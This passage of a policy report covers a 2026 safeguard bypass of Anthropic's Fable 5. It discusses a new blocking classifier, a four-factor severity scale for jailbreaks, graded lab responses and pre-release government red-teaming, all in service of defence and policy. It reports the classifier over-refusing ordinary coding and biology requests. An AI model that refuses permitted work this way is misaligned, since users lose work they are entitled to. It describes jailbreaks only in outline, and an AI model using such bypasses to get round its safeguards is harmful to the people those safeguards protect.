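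The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much a two-week suspension delays a selected defender. If the defender uses Opus 4.6 for the first two weeks and Mythos Preview after that, a patch takes 10.7 rounds on average instead of 10.2. If the defender has to stop work for those two weeks, the patch takes 12.2 rounds, which is longer than the 11.7 an adversary with Opus 4.6 needs for an exploit. Having another model ready therefore preserves most of the defender's lead.

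### What the new classifier achieved

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the information that still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the classifier's security benefit is doubtful, because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The classifier would add protection mainly if the technique could have been extended to flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Meanwhile, it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

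Within days of the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a request to Fable 5 for research on bypasses, made while writing the article, led the classifier to switch the conversation to Opus 4.8. These complaints don't show how often the problem occurred, but Anthropic acknowledged it and promised to make the classifier more precise.

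In a later outside test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a search for universal bypasses, while two rival models did not, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026).

### A severity scale for bypasses

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It scores each bypass, or "jailbreak", on four questions:

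- **Capability gain:** how far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the bypass into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the method?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A bypass with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the lab has no quick repair, or if a narrow bypass has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

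In its examples, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and help with a harmless exercise from common security tutorials as CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a very similar framework in November. Kumari's *Explained* describes its aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, version 1.0 uses almost the same four questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that the Forum's framework grew out of Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

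Two invented cases show how the scoring works, using the Forum's range of 0 to 3.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Case B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Case A scores higher but is less serious because the bypass, which anyone can find and use, offers nothing that existing tools don't. Anthropic's draft would stop scoring at the zero, and the Forum would leave the case to the lab's ordinary policies.

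Case B unlocks abilities far beyond existing tools across unrelated kinds of attack, though few people could find or use the method. If someone published the method, its discoverability score could rise from 0 to 3 in a day. The lab should therefore fix Case B while the method is still obscure instead of waiting for the total score to rise.

Capability gain can also fall as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. Before that, a bypass that let a model find the flaw would have been severe. The same bypass would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the reviewers compared.

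By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would also get CJS-0. That makes sense if the aim is to measure what attackers gain, but Anthropic wrote the draft after the suspension and benefits from a rule that makes capability gain decisive. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and suggests moving the work to an independent security organisation. Publishing through the Forum broadens ownership but still leaves it with AI developers.

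Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on a severity score alone. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. For that reason, CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on those scores. Similarly, a bypass is more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The lab can rate the bypass technique, but each customer has to judge what it could do in their own systems.

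A lab can rate only the bypasses it hears about. Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 on the platform HackerOne. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. Most labs exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes.

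### Responses from mildest to strongest

A lab should use the mildest response that stops the harm, since every stronger one takes more away from defenders.

| Response | When it makes sense | What dependent defenders lose | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a classifier | The bypass is narrow or adds little to existing tools | More of their legitimate requests go to an older model | Works only on copies that the lab hosts |
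| Tighten throttling | Suspicious activity is growing and the lab hasn't found the method | Long scans and automated work become slower | Works only on copies that the lab hosts |
| Suspend a tier | A broad bypass or stolen accounts affect that tier | Members lose its permissions and have to move their work | Cannot take the model from people who have downloaded it |
| Withdraw the model | The bypass is broad, easy and public, and milder measures fail | Everyone returns to an older or rival model, and connected tools may stop | The lab can stop distributing the weights, but existing copies still work |

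In severe cases, the lab may have to act before it understands the bypass. Anthropic plans to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms that a bypass belongs to the most severe class, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Confirmation takes time, so a lab could tighten a classifier for the affected kind of request while it checks. It should also announce when it will review the restriction, because defenders need to know whether to wait or switch to another model.

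Suspending one tier is useful only if the lab can separate the tiers in practice. In June, Anthropic had trusted partners on Mythos 5 and the public on Fable 5, but it could not immediately exclude foreign nationals from either. According to Greenberg Traurig's briefing, checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because a company's internal tools can send a foreign employee's requests to the model automatically. To avoid another complete shutdown, a lab needs to be able to suspend access by organisation, country and type of user.

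Defenders can prepare for a suspension too. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that calls the model and be ready to disable or reroute it. Before switching, they should check whether their contracts and data rules allow them to use the replacement. A security team that waits until a suspension to do this could lose several days before its first search with the replacement.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the lab can publish a better-guarded version and warn people who use the old one, but attackers have no reason to update. The lab can still help defenders by paying for patches or giving them access to a stronger model. Defenders also benefit from the lab's lack of control over downloaded weights, because a self-hosted backup of the kind Hugging Face recommends would have stayed available during the June suspension.

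### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive, the White House issued an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) established a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched six weeks later, appears to be that clearinghouse. Anthropic says it worked with officials while they developed the order's approach, and that it had already been cooperating with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

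Greenberg Traurig knows of no case before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

When the models returned, Anthropic promised to expand the testing. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards. Before a broad release, these partners can run their own evaluations and try to bypass the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will help them. The company will also provide computing power for government research, share significant bypasses quickly, and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response.

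Anthropic made these commitments voluntarily, and its announcement doesn't specify how long the government will have for testing or whether it can delay a release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a "government-mandated preview" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, but doesn't give its legal basis. So developers still can't be sure which test results would allow them to release a model. Anthropic wants regulation that applies the rules equally to all frontier developers.

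More testing before release won't find every bypass. Before Fable 5 launched, the UK's AI Security Institute found one within hours, and Amazon's researchers still reported another within days of the launch. But government evaluators who have tested the new model and its predecessors can check a report much faster. They can run the reported tasks on the older models to see whether the bypass gives an attacker anything new before deciding whether to take the model away from defenders.
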